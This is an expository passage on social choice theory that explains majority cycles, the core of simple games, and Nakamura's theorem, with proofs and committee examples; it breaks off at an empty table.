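# How many alternatives it takes to produce a majority cycle

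## Majority dominance, cycles and the core

In a majority cycle, a majority of voters prefers one option to a second, a majority prefers the second to a third, and a majority prefers the third to the first. This can happen even when every voter ranks the options consistently. Economists and political scientists also call it the Condorcet paradox or the paradox of voting, and they study it within social choice theory, the field concerned with how groups turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. A cycle can mean that whichever option the group picks, a majority would have preferred another.

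The smallest example has three voters and three options.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that this takes three different majorities. Any two of them share one voter, but nobody belongs to all three. The same cycle appears in an electorate of any size that splits into equal thirds with these rankings, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents it. A cycle needs at least three options and three voters. With two options there is only one comparison, and with two voters a majority requires both, so voters who agree on a over b and on b over c must also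 agree on a over c.

The paradox is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in a treatise of 1785. His first example, which Barnett reproduces in translation in *The French Connection*, had sixty voters. Twenty-three ranked the candidates A, B, C; seventeen ranked them B, C, A; two B, A, C; ten C, A, B; and eight C, B, A. So B beat C by 42 to 18, C beat A by 35 to 25, and A beat B by 33 to 27. Condorcet called such a result a contradictory system and took it as a sign of uncertainty in the voters' opinions, but not as a reason to give up pairwise voting. He proposed accepting the pairwise results in order, starting with the largest majority, and disregarding the weakest once the others had settled the outcome. In this example, B over C and C over A are kept, A over B is dropped, and B is elected. He also observed that contradictory systems cannot arise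 when more than half of the voters put the same candidate first, or when a pairwise result counts only if it has "a plurality of one third". The second condition was an early suggestion that requiring larger majorities can prevent cycles. According to the article *Truth and Probability*, he became a more ardent believer in democratic decision making after finding the paradox.

His discovery was then forgotten for almost a century. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, partly blames the jury theorem in the same book, which concerns votes between two verdicts. It obscured the paradox until the Scottish economist Duncan Black separated the two ideas in 1958. The mathematician Isaac Todhunter, writing about Condorcet in 1865, complained that his propositions were "not consistent with each other" and so, in McLean's view, missed the essential problem. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician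 better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered the paradox independently and in 1876 gave the cycle its modern name. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, works through one of his examples, which has eleven electors and four candidates. In it, a beats d, d beats c and c beats b, each by six votes to five, while b beats a by seven to four. Barnett quotes McLean's remark that the theory of voting has been "discovered four times and lost three times". The fourth discoverer was the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved around 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

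### Alternatives, rules and dominance

Kumabe and Mihara (2010), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, give the usual definitions of most of the terms needed to state the problem for voting rules in general. An *alternative* is any option that a group might vote on, and an *agenda* is the set of alternatives from which it must choose on a given occasion. If a town council has opinions about four sites for a library but only two are for sale, the four sites are the alternatives and those two make up the agenda. Agendas are finite unless stated otherwise.

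A voter who prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x. A *profile* lists one preference for each voter, as the table above does. The voters in that table have *linear orders*. A linear order is total, meaning that the voter prefers one of any two alternatives to the other, and transitive, meaning that a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A weaker condition is that a preference be *acyclic*, meaning that a voter who prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on down to xₘ does not prefer xₘ to x₁, however long the chain. If a voter prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, but has no preference between tea and cocoa, her preference is acyclic but not transitive. If she preferred cocoa to tea, it would be cyclic.

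A *winning coalition* is a set of voters whose shared preference for x over y is enough for the rule to rank x over y; every other coalition is losing. A *simple game* is a voting rule described completely by its list of winning coalitions, which must include at least one coalition but not the empty one. Majority rule among three voters is the simple game with winning coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. If voter 1 chairs a three-member board that can act only with the consent of the chair and at least one other member, the winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The Borda count, which awards more points for higher places in a ranking, is not a simple game, because how it ranks two candidates depends on where voters place the others. Miller distinguishes an absolute majority, which is more than half of all voters, from a simple majority, which is more than half of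 those who express a preference. The two agree whenever every voter has a linear order.

Given a simple game and a profile, x *dominates* y if every member of some winning coalition prefers x to y. The *core* of an agenda is the set of alternatives on it that no other alternative on it dominates. When the three voters in the table decide by majority, the core of the agenda {a, b} is {a}, that of {b, c} is {b}, and that of {a, c} is {c}, but the core of {a, b, c} is empty. Suppose instead that voter 1 is the chair, with the shorter list of winning coalitions, and the rankings are unchanged. Then a still dominates b, and b still dominates c, but the two voters who prefer c to a no longer form a winning coalition. Nothing dominates a, so the core of {a, b, c} is {a}.

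A *cycle* is a list of alternatives in which each dominates the next and the last dominates the first. Its length is the number of alternatives in it. The cycle in the table has length three, and Dodgson's has length four.

### A committee of five

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority. Any three or more members form a winning coalition, so there are sixteen winning coalitions. The rule is *monotonic*, meaning a winning coalition that gains members still wins. It is *proper*, meaning the complement of a winning coalition (everyone outside it) always loses, since at most two members are outside. It is also *strong*, meaning the complement of a losing coalition always wins, since at least three members are outside. It has no *veto player*, a voter who belongs to every winning coalition, because any four members can win without the fifth.

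These properties come apart when the committee changes the number of votes it requires.

| Votes required out of five | Proper | Strong | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | yes | none |
| 3 | yes | yes | none |
| 4 | yes | no | none |
| 5 | yes | no | all five |

If two votes suffice in a five-member committee, members 1 and 2 may prefer x to y while the other three prefer y to x. Each alternative then dominates the other, which makes a cycle of length two and leaves the core of the agenda {x, y} empty. If the committee requires four votes and splits three to two over x and y, neither side wins, and both alternatives stay in the core. A rule that is monotonic, proper and strong avoids both outcomes. If the voters have linear orders, the rule picks a winner from every pair of alternatives, and the pairwise results form a *tournament*, as in a round-robin competition without draws.

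Without monotonicity, a proper rule can allow two alternatives to dominate each other. Suppose that {1, 2} and {3, 4} are the only winning coalitions in a committee of five. The rule is proper because their complements, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 5}, both lose. But if the two pairs disagree about x and y, each alternative dominates the other. The definition of dominance still works without monotonicity. Suppose a rule counts {1, 2, 3} as winning but not {1, 2, 3, 4}. If all four members prefer x to y, x still dominates y because the first three form a winning coalition. Kumabe and Mihara therefore do not assume monotonicity. Some other authors define dominance more strictly, requiring the full set of people who prefer x to y to be a winning coalition. Under that definition, x would not dominate y if exactly these four members preferred it.

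### Cycles that leave something undominated

The three-voter example has both a cycle and an empty core, but a cycle can also occur when the core is not empty. Suppose all three voters rank a fourth alternative, d, first and keep the others in the same order. Then a still beats b, b still beats c, and c still beats a, so the cycle remains. But d beats each of them by three votes to none, so nothing dominates d and the core is {d}.

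The fourth alternative, d, can beat all the others without being anyone's first choice. In one of Miller's profiles, everyone ranks it second. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, d, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, d, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them c, d, a, b. Voters 2 and 3 prefer d to a, voters 1 and 3 prefer it to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer it to c. A different majority supports d in each comparison, and d is a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other. If each voter moves d down one place, it loses all three comparisons and the core is empty again.

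An alternative can also belong to the core without beating anything. Kumabe and Mihara give an example in which the voters have acyclic preferences but leave some pairs unranked. Voter 1 prefers a to b, b to c, and a to d. Voter 2 prefers b to c, c to a, and b to d. Voter 3 prefers c to a, a to b, and c to d. The alternatives a, b and c form the usual majority cycle, so each is beaten by another. Every voter prefers something to d, but each prefers a different alternative, so no majority agrees on a replacement and the core is {d}. Membership in the core therefore doesn't show that an alternative is best for the group, only that no winning coalition prefers the same rival to it.

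### Why acyclicity is the right condition

A cycle does not always empty the core, but dominance is acyclic exactly when every finite agenda has a nonempty core. If dominance is acyclic, a simple search finds a core member on any finite agenda. The search starts at any alternative and keeps moving to another on the agenda that dominates the current one, stopping when there is none. Since the agenda is finite, the search must either stop or return to an alternative it has already visited. Returning would complete a cycle, so the search must stop, and the alternative where it stops is in the core because nothing on the agenda dominates it.

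Now suppose that there is a cycle, and let the agenda consist of the alternatives in it. Each is dominated by another, so the core is empty. Acyclic dominance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a non-empty core on every finite agenda. In the example where everyone ranks d first, the core contains d whenever d is available, but the core is empty on the agenda {a, b, c}.

How much a cycle matters depends on whether people vote before or after they learn the agenda, the set of available alternatives. Kumabe and Mihara contrast the two cases. In the one Arrow had in mind, voters report their preferences first, so the rule has to handle any possible agenda, and a cycle among any alternatives is a threat. In the other, the group learns the agenda first, so it needs an undominated alternative on that agenda only. If there is one, a cycle among the remaining alternatives does no harm.

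Transitivity would also rule out cycles. If dominance is transitive and two alternatives never dominate each other, a chain in which x₁ dominates x₂, x₂ dominates x₃ and so on to xₘ implies that x₁ dominates xₘ, so xₘ cannot dominate x₁. But transitivity is not necessary for a non-empty core. In the example of the board with a chair, a dominates b and b dominates c, but a does not dominate c because only the chair prefers a to c. Dominance is still acyclic, and every agenda has a non-empty core. The board's choices do not follow a ranking, however. When offered only a and c, it has no ground for rejecting either, but when b is also available, it must reject c because b dominates c.

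In a tournament this distinction disappears. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, note the standard fact that a tournament without cycles is transitive, and that a tournament with any cycle contains one of length three. In Dodgson's four-candidate example, c beats a by seven votes to four, so a, d and c form a cycle of three inside the longer one. Acyclicity and transitivity differ only when some pairs are left undecided by ties, high quotas or a chair's veto. Ties and high quotas can also allow a longer cycle with no cycle of three inside it. A chair's veto rules out cycles of every length if the chair's preference is acyclic, because x dominates y only if the chair prefers x to y.

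The restriction to finite agendas is also necessary. A person who always prefers the larger of two whole numbers has a transitive preference but has no favorite whole number.

In a finite agenda, every alternative can be dominated only if there is a cycle. Two alternatives cannot form a cycle under a monotonic and proper rule, because at most one of them dominates the other. Three are enough under majority rule with three voters, although the board with a chair still had an undominated alternative under the same profile. In 1979, the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura settled the general question of how many alternatives an agenda must have before some profile leaves all of them dominated. His answer is now known as the Nakamura number.

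## Why a short agenda always leaves an undominated alternative

How many alternatives a rule can handle depends on how much its winning coalitions overlap. The *Nakamura number* of a rule, usually written ν (the Greek letter nu), is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no voter in common. If some voter belongs to every winning coalition, no such collection exists and the number counts as infinite. In the notation of Kumabe and Mihara, where W is the set of all winning coalitions,

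ν(W) = min { |W′| : W′ ⊆ W and ⋂W′ = ∅ }.

Here |W′| is the number of coalitions in the collection W′, and ⋂W′ is the set of voters who belong to all of them.

In the committee of five that decides by majority, any two winning coalitions overlap, because two separate groups of three would need six people. But three winning coalitions need not have a common member. {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share only member 3, who is not in {1, 2, 4, 5}. The Nakamura number is therefore three. Replacing {1, 2, 4, 5} with {1, 2, 4} gives the same result, because removing people from a coalition never adds to what it shares with others. Anyone looking for the Nakamura number can thus ignore any winning coalition that contains a smaller winning coalition.

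If two votes are enough, {1, 2} and {3, 4} both win and share no member, so the number is two. If the committee requires four votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most one member, so it takes five coalitions for every member to be left out of at least one, and the number is five. The number is infinite under unanimity and for the three-member board that cannot act without its chair.

The Nakamura number is never one, since a winning coalition always has at least one member. It is two exactly when two winning coalitions have no member in common. A monotonic rule with two such coalitions is not proper, because the complement of one contains the other and so wins too. Without monotonicity, a proper rule can have a Nakamura number of two, as in the earlier committee whose only winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

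The Nakamura number also has an upper limit. Suppose that no voter has a veto and that the smallest winning coalition has s members. For each of those members, some winning coalition leaves that person out. These s coalitions and the original one have no voter in common, so the Nakamura number is at most s + 1. In the five-member committee, this limit is four under majority rule, one more than the true value, and five when four votes are necessary, which is exact. When no voter has a veto, some coalition can win without including everyone, so s is at most n − 1, where n is the number of voters, and the Nakamura number is at most n.

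### Nakamura's theorem

Suppose every voter has an acyclic preference. By Nakamura's theorem, the core of an agenda is nonempty at every profile if and only if the agenda is finite and has fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number.

A five-member committee that decides by majority can therefore always find an undominated alternative among two, but not always among three. If it requires four votes, it can always find one among four alternatives. The board with a chair can do so on any finite agenda. When the number of alternatives reaches the Nakamura number, the core is empty at one or more profiles, but it may be nonempty at many others. For example, if all five committee members have the same favorite, that alternative is in the core however many others there are.

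The limit stays the same if voters must supply complete rankings instead of meeting only the weaker requirement of acyclicity. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, note that their results, which include Nakamura's theorem as a special case, remain true for linear orders and for weak orders, which are rankings that allow ties. A short agenda still guarantees an undominated alternative because every ranking is acyclic. The other half of the theorem requires a profile that empties the core on any agenda that is too long, and such a profile can be built from linear orders.

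### Proof of the guarantee

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a finite agenda has m alternatives, where m is smaller than the Nakamura number, and the core is empty at some profile.

1. Since the core is empty, something dominates each alternative x. Choose one alternative that does so and call it x⁺. Also choose a winning coalition Sₓ whose members all prefer x⁺ to x.
2. This gives one coalition for each alternative, so there are at most m different coalitions. Since m is smaller than the Nakamura number, some voter belongs to all of them.
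3. Start at any alternative x₀ and move to the one chosen to dominate it, x₁ = x₀⁺. Then move to x₂ = x₁⁺, and so on. The agenda is finite, so the sequence must eventually return to an alternative it has already visited.
4. The shared voter belongs to the coalition behind every move, so she prefers each alternative in the sequence to the one before it. When the sequence returns to an earlier alternative, it completes a cycle in her own preference. But her preference is acyclic, so the core cannot have been empty.

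The sequence need not return to its starting point. In an illustration by Kumabe and Mihara, it runs from x₀ through x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, then back to x₂. The cycle does not include x₀ or x₁, but x₂, x₃ and x₄ are enough for a contradiction.

Suppose a five-member committee is choosing among three sites for a library, a, b and c, and one site defeats another only with four votes. If every site lost to another, the defeats might look like this: everyone except member 1 prefers b to a, everyone except member 2 prefers c to b, and everyone except member 3 prefers a to c. Members 4 and 5 would then have cyclic preferences, which we assume no member has. The same problem arises with any three coalitions of at least four members, because together they leave out at most three people. With four sites, at least one member would still belong to every coalition. With five sites, each coalition can leave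 out a different member, so a majority cycle may be possible without anyone having cyclic preferences.

Members 4 and 5 have no special power under this rule. The contradiction involves them only because of the coalitions chosen in the example, and with other coalitions it would involve someone else. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so the contradiction always involves that player, however many alternatives there are.

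The proof can also be finished more quickly. An acyclic relation on a finite set always has an undominated element, so the agenda contains some alternative x to which the shared voter prefers nothing. But she belongs to Sₓ, whose members all prefer x⁺ to x, which is a contradiction. According to Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first proved the general result about acyclic relations in their 1944 book on game theory, and the economists Amartya Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik rediscovered it around 1970. The shorter ending also works for a voter with a cyclic preference, as long as the agenda contains an alternative to which she prefers nothing.

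### The shortest possible cycle

The same reasoning sets a minimum length for cycles. Muto (1984), in *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences*, proves that no dominance cycle can have fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. Suppose that k alternatives form a cycle, and choose a winning coalition for each of the k dominations in it. If some voter belonged to all k coalitions, she would prefer each alternative to the next around the cycle, so her preference would be cyclic. The k coalitions therefore have no voter in common, and k must be at least the Nakamura number.

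This limit does not depend on the size of the agenda. If the five-member committee requires four votes, a cycle must involve at least five alternatives, even if there are a hundred to choose from. A cycle can be longer than the minimum. Dodgson's example with eleven electors has a cycle of four alternatives, although the Nakamura number of majority rule among eleven voters is three.

The limit on cycles gives a second proof of Nakamura's guarantee. On a finite agenda, an empty core requires a cycle, and a cycle requires at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number. An agenda with fewer alternatives therefore has no cycles. A search that repeatedly moves to a dominating alternative never revisits one on such an agenda, so with m alternatives it reaches an undominated one after at most m − 1 moves.

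When the number of alternatives equals the Nakamura number, the core is empty only if all the alternatives form a cycle, because no shorter cycle is possible. If five committee members choose among three sites by majority and no site is undominated, the three sites must form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. With a fourth site, the cycle need not include every site, since three might form a cycle while the fourth loses to one of them.

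### Two ways to state the theorem

Nakamura's theorem is about the core, but it has an equivalent form about cycles. Dominance is acyclic at every profile if and only if every finite agenda drawn from the available alternatives has fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number. If there are finitely many alternatives, the condition is that their total number is smaller than the Nakamura number.

The two forms agree because the theorem covers all profiles, even though a single profile can have both a cycle and a nonempty core. For example, if three voters produce a majority cycle among a, b and c but all rank d first, d is in the core. If the same voters instead rank d last, the cycle remains and d loses to a, b and c, so the core is empty.

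The same change works for any rule and any cycle. If voters keep their preferences among the alternatives in the cycle but all rank those alternatives above the others, the cycle remains and every alternative outside it loses unanimously to those inside it. Every alternative is then dominated, so the core is empty. A rule that can produce a cycle on some agenda can therefore also produce an empty core on that agenda. Conversely, if dominance is acyclic, every finite agenda has a nonempty core.

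The core version suits a group that knows its agenda before it votes, and the cycle version is for a group that must vote first. For example, five councillors who decide by majority can be sure of an undominated site if they know that only two sites are for sale, but they cannot be sure of one if they must vote on four sites before learning which are available.

### Why the agenda must be finite

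Suppose that the agenda consists of all the whole numbers and that every voter prefers larger numbers to smaller ones. Each number then loses to the next under any rule, even a unanimity rule, whose Nakamura number is infinite, so the core is empty. Yet there is no cycle, because a number can dominate only smaller ones. The proof of the guarantee fails at its third step because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on never repeats a number.

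Kumabe and Mihara (2007), in *Computability of simple games*, show that for every infinite agenda, some voter preferences leave no alternative undominated. Suppose all voters prefer each alternative in an infinite list of different alternatives x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on to every earlier one, and prefer x₁ to everything not on the list. Each voter's preference is transitive, but every alternative is dominated by another. Therefore, no rule can guarantee a nonempty core for an infinite agenda, such as all the possible ways to divide a budget between two departments, if voters may have any acyclic preferences.

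The two forms of the theorem differ when the agenda is infinite. A veto player guarantees acyclic dominance on any agenda, but a nonempty core only on a finite one. For example, if the agenda is a set of numbers with no largest member, and the chair and the other two board members all prefer larger numbers, dominance has no cycle, but the core is empty because every number is dominated by a larger one.

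As Ishikawa and Nakamura restate Nakamura's theorem, the core is nonempty at every profile only if there is a veto player or the Nakamura number is larger than the number of alternatives. This condition is also sufficient if the set of alternatives is finite. Kumabe and Mihara point out that this version leaves out a second necessary condition, that the set must be finite. Including it simplifies the proof. Nakamura had allowed for infinitely many voters, so his proof could involve infinite unions and intersections of coalitions. With a finite agenda, finitely many of these operations are enough. This allowed Kumabe and Mihara to extend the theorem to infinite electorates in which only some sets of voters count as coalitions, such as those whose membership a computer program can check.

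### From majority rule to Nakamura's theorem

The work that led to the theorem began with restrictions on what voters may prefer. In 1961, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson published a condition that ensures a nonempty core under majority rule. Salles describes it as related to, but more general than, Duncan Black's single-peaked preferences, which apply when voters judge alternatives by their position along a line. In *The core of a simple game with ordinal preferences*, Nakamura (1975) proved that Dummett and Farquharson's condition also ensures a nonempty core in any proper simple game, and gave a much simpler proof than theirs.

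His 1979 theorem allows voters to have any acyclic preferences and restricts the number of alternatives instead. He had written it by 1975, the date that he and his colleague Shin Ishikawa give for the manuscript. Before it was published, Nakamura, Ishikawa and the game theorist Bezalel Peleg had used it in other work on social choice. Nakamura died the year it was published.

His title, *The Vetoers in a Simple Game with Ordinal Preferences*, fits a consequence that Muto includes in his statement of the theorem. If there are at least as many alternatives as voters, only a rule with a veto player can guarantee a nonempty core, because without one the Nakamura number is at most the number of voters. A committee of five choosing among five or more sites therefore has to give at least one member a veto if it wants that guarantee.

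Ishikawa and Nakamura extended the theorem the same year to rules under which some alternatives need more support than others. In a simple game, a coalition that can bring about one alternative can bring about any of them. In a characteristic function game, which is more general, each alternative has its own list of *effective* coalitions, those with the power to bring it about. Alternative x dominates alternative y if everyone in some coalition effective for x prefers x to y.

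The condition for a nonempty core must now account for these separate lists. A game has what Ishikawa and Nakamura call the complete intersection property if, for every way of choosing one effective coalition for each alternative, the chosen coalitions have a voter in common. They prove that the core is nonempty at every profile only if the game has this property, and that on a finite agenda the property is also sufficient. The proof of sufficiency again starts from a cycle. Each alternative in a cycle dominates the next, so one effective coalition for each of them accounts for the whole cycle, and a voter who belonged to all those coalitions would have a cyclic preference. When every alternative has the same effective coalitions, the property reduces to Nakamura's original condition.

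If only the number of supporters matters, the property is easy to check. The test counts the voters whose support each alternative does not need, then adds up these counts. Ishikawa and Nakamura use their theorem to derive a result they credit to I. Polishchuk, that the core is nonempty at every profile exactly when this sum is smaller than the number of voters. If the sum is smaller, at least one voter must belong to all the chosen coalitions. Otherwise, the coalitions can be chosen so that each voter is missing from at least one.

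Suppose a committee of five must decide whether to lease, renovate or sell a building. Leasing and renovating need three votes each, but selling needs all five. Leasing and renovating can each pass without two of the votes, and selling can't pass without any of them, so the missing votes sum to four and there is always an undominated option. If selling needs only four votes, the sum rises to five and the guarantee disappears. Members 1 and 2 might rank renovating first, selling second and leasing third, while members 3 and 4 prefer selling, then leasing, then renovating, and member 5 prefers leasing, then renovating, then selling. Leasing then beats renovating with three votes, renovating beats selling with three, and selling beats leasing with the four it needs.

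## Building a cyclic profile from winning coalitions

Besides the guarantee for short agendas, Nakamura's theorem states that any agenda with at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number has an empty core at some profile. The proof constructs such a profile by reversing the earlier argument. A voter who belonged to every coalition behind a cycle would need a cyclic preference. If no voter belongs to all of them, each voter can reject one comparison whose coalition excludes them and still rank the alternatives consistently.

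The idea is Nakamura's. Ishikawa and Nakamura published a somewhat simpler version of his proof in 1979, and Muto later used the same idea for finite agendas.

### Cutting the circle

Suppose that k winning coalitions, L₀ to Lₖ₋₁, have no member in common, and let x₀ to xₖ₋₁ be k alternatives. We want everyone in Lⱼ to prefer xⱼ₊₁ to xⱼ, with the indices wrapping around so that everyone in the last coalition, Lₖ₋₁, prefers x₀ to xₖ₋₁.

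The following steps give each voter a ranking.

1. Find a coalition Lₘ to which the voter does not belong. There is at least one, because nobody belongs to all k.
2. Cut the circle between xₘ and xₘ₊₁. The cycle needs only the members of Lₘ to prefer xₘ₊₁ to xₘ, so it can do without this voter's support there.
3. Put xₘ at the top of the ranking and go backward around the circle, through xₘ₋₁, xₘ₋₂ and so on, until xₘ₊₁ takes the last place.

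With four alternatives, for example, a voter missing from L₁ ranks them x₁, x₀, x₃, x₂. She supports x₁ over x₀, x₀ over x₃ and x₃ over x₂, and opposes only x₂ over x₁.

If a voter belongs to coalition Lⱼ, her circle is cut somewhere else, because the cut always goes at a coalition she is missing from. Everywhere except at the cut, her ranking puts each alternative directly below the next one on the circle, so she ranks xⱼ₊₁ directly above xⱼ. Every member of Lⱼ therefore prefers xⱼ₊₁ to xⱼ, and since Lⱼ is a winning coalition, xⱼ₊₁ dominates xⱼ. This holds for all k coalitions, so each alternative loses to the next one around the circle and the cycle is complete.

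A consistent voter must oppose at least one comparison in the cycle, and here each voter opposes exactly one. With n voters, there are therefore n opposing votes across the whole cycle. Under a quota rule, it makes sense to spread them evenly by cutting the circle at each point for about the same number of voters.

For a voter missing from several coalitions, the cut can go at any of them. When there are infinitely many voters and only some sets of them count as coalitions, careless choices could make the supporters of an alternative a set that does not count. Kumabe and Mihara avoid this by always cutting at the first coalition on the list that the voter is missing from. If the coalitions are the sets whose membership a computer program can check, another program can work out any voter's ranking by going through L₀, L₁ and the rest in order.

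### A cycle for five voters

In the five-member committee that decides by majority, the coalitions L₀ = {1, 2, 3}, L₁ = {3, 4, 5} and L₂ = {1, 2, 4, 5} have no member in common. Each voter is missing from exactly one of them, so the construction determines every voter's ranking.

| Voters | Missing from | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | L₁ | x₁ | x₀ | x₂ |
| 3 | L₂ | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ |
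| 4 and 5 | L₀ | x₀ | x₂ | x₁ |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer x₁ to x₀, so x₁ beats x₀ by three votes to two. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer x₂ to x₁, so x₂ beats x₁ by three to two. Everyone except voter 3 prefers x₀ to x₂, so x₀ beats x₂ by four to one. The supporters in each comparison are exactly the coalition that the construction started from, and the opposing votes add up to five (two, two and one).

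If L₂ were {1, 2, 4} instead, voter 5 would be missing from both L₀ and L₂, and her circle could be cut at either one without changing the cycle. Cutting it at L₀ gives the same profile as before. Cutting it at L₂ gives her voter 3's ranking, so x₁ beats x₀ by four to one and the other two results are three to two.

The construction does not depend on counting votes, so it also works when members have unequal power. Suppose that member 1, the chair, can carry a decision with any one ally, and that the other four members can defeat her only if they all agree. Any two winning coalitions overlap, but {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4, 5} have no common member, so the Nakamura number is three. Taking these coalitions as L₀, L₁ and L₂ gives the chair the ranking x₂, x₁, x₀ and member 2 the ranking x₁, x₀, x₂. Member 3 has the ranking x₀, x₂, x₁, and members 4 and 5 can have the same one.

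Now x₁ dominates x₀ with the support of only the chair and member 2, while the other three members prefer x₀. The chair and members 3, 4 and 5 prefer x₂ to x₁, and everyone but the chair prefers x₀ to x₂. Under majority rule the same rankings would produce no cycle, because x₀ would beat both other alternatives.

The construction also works when the alternatives are not on an equal footing. In the more general games of Ishikawa and Nakamura, each alternative has its own list of effective coalitions, so the coalition behind each comparison must be effective for the alternative meant to win it. The rest of the construction is unchanged, and it shows why the core can be empty whenever a game lacks their complete intersection property. The earlier committee that had to lease, renovate or sell a building is an example. If x₀ is selling, x₁ renovating and x₂ leasing, its profile is the one in the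 table with members 3 and 5 exchanged.

If a rule has two winning coalitions that do not overlap, the circle has only two alternatives, and the construction produces the same kind of split as in the earlier committee of five, where two votes were enough to win. Kumabe and Mihara (2008) note in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* that every improper rule has two such coalitions.

### Longer agendas

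When the agenda has more than k alternatives, every voter can rank the extra ones below those in the cycle. The extra alternatives then lose unanimously to those in the cycle, and the core is still empty. Taking k to be the Nakamura number covers every agenda with at least that many alternatives, which completes the proof of Nakamura's theorem.

As the earlier example with unranked pairs showed, an extra alternative stays in the core unless all members of some winning coalition prefer the same other alternative to it. Kumabe and Mihara therefore have everybody prefer x₀ to each extra alternative, and their basic construction includes no other preferences about the extras. In Muto's version, voters rank the extras below every alternative in the cycle and are indifferent among them, so the extras dominate nothing.

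Another method is to lengthen the cycle. When there are more alternatives than coalitions, Ishikawa and Nakamura add the set of all voters to the list of coalitions as many times as necessary. There is still no voter who belongs to every coalition, and because every voter belongs to the added ones, no voter's circle is cut there. In the five-voter example, adding x₃ and letting L₃ be the whole committee gives the following rankings.

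| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₁ | x₀ | x₃ | x₂ |
| 3 | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ | x₃ |
| 4 and 5 | x₀ | x₃ | x₂ | x₁ |

Here x₁ beats x₀ and x₂ beats x₁, each by three to two, x₃ beats x₂ by four to one, and x₀ beats x₃ unanimously. The new alternative, x₃, is directly below x₀ in every ranking but is still part of the cycle. If the committee started with x₀ and voted on replacing it with x₁, then x₂, then x₃, each replacement would win. The committee would end up with x₃, although all five members prefer x₀.

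Each repetition of this step adds one alternative, so a rule can produce cycles of every length from its Nakamura number upward if there are enough alternatives.

### Why requiring complete rankings does not help

The threshold stays the same when voters must rank all the alternatives, because every voter in the construction already has a linear order. Cycles can therefore occur even when no voter's preferences are incomplete or barely consistent.

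A majority cycle can arise even when voters hold only a few of the possible rankings. The k rankings in the construction are all rotations of a single ranking, so each can be obtained from another by moving alternatives from the top to the bottom without changing their order. The cycle uses at most three of the six possible rankings when there are three alternatives, and at most five of 120 when there are five. Restricting voters' preferences can prevent cycles only if it excludes at least one ranking from every such construction.

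Kumabe and Mihara also give a construction in which voters have far fewer preferences. Each voter prefers xⱼ₊₁ to xⱼ if she belongs to Lⱼ, and has no other preferences among the alternatives in the cycle. In the five-voter example, voters 1 and 2 prefer x₁ to x₀ and x₀ to x₂, but have no preference between x₁ and x₂. The three pairwise votes are then three to none, three to none and four to none.

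The dissenting votes in the full rankings come from transitivity. A voter with transitive preferences who prefers x₁ to x₀ and x₀ to x₂ must also prefer x₁ to x₂, so she opposes the third comparison. To obtain linear orders, Kumabe and Mihara sort voters by the first coalition each is missing from, give each voter all the preferences in the cycle except the one assigned to that coalition, and then add whatever preferences transitivity requires.

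The sparse version makes the dominance relation easy to read. No voter has a preference between alternatives that are not neighbors on the circle, so the only dominations among the k alternatives are those in the cycle. The full rankings can produce others, as in the longer cycle above, where x₀ also beats x₂. But they show that the cycle does not depend on voters lacking preferences between some alternatives.

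The difference can matter for non-monotonic rules if dominance requires the full set of people who prefer x to y to be a winning coalition. The committee of five whose only winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {3, 4} is an example. In the sparse version, members 1 and 2 prefer x₁, members 3 and 4 prefer x₀, and member 5 has no preference, so each alternative dominates the other even under this strict definition. If member 5 must rank the two, she joins one side and turns it into a losing coalition of three. No profile of linear orders can put two alternatives in a cycle, because the two sides are always complements and the rule is proper. This problem does not arise under the definition of dominance in Nakamura's theorem.

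### The shortest cycle

If there are enough alternatives, the construction produces a cycle whose length equals the rule's Nakamura number. No cycle can have fewer alternatives than that, so this is the shortest cycle the rule can produce.

The construction works with any collection of winning coalitions that have no common member. In a smallest such collection, with k coalitions, each coalition lacks at least one voter who belongs to all the others. Otherwise, that coalition could be removed and the rest would still have no common member. All k rotations therefore appear in the profile, and the electorate has at least k voters. The construction adds no voters, whereas the method David McGarvey published in 1953 chooses an electorate to fit a desired pattern of majorities.

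Muto proves that using a smallest collection also ensures that the resulting cycle contains only the intended dominations. Suppose that the Nakamura number is four, so that x₀ dominates x₃, x₃ dominates x₂, x₂ dominates x₁ and x₁ dominates x₀. If x₀ also dominated x₂, then x₀, x₂ and x₁ would form a cycle. If x₂ dominated x₀, then x₂, x₀ and x₃ would form one. Neither is possible, because a Nakamura number of four rules out cycles of three alternatives. Any extra domination in a longer cycle would likewise create a shorter cycle.

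The four-member committee that requires three votes uses a rule of this kind. Its smallest collection of winning coalitions with no common member consists of the four coalitions that each leave out one person. The construction gives the rankings in the middle column below.

| Voter | Four alternatives | Five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
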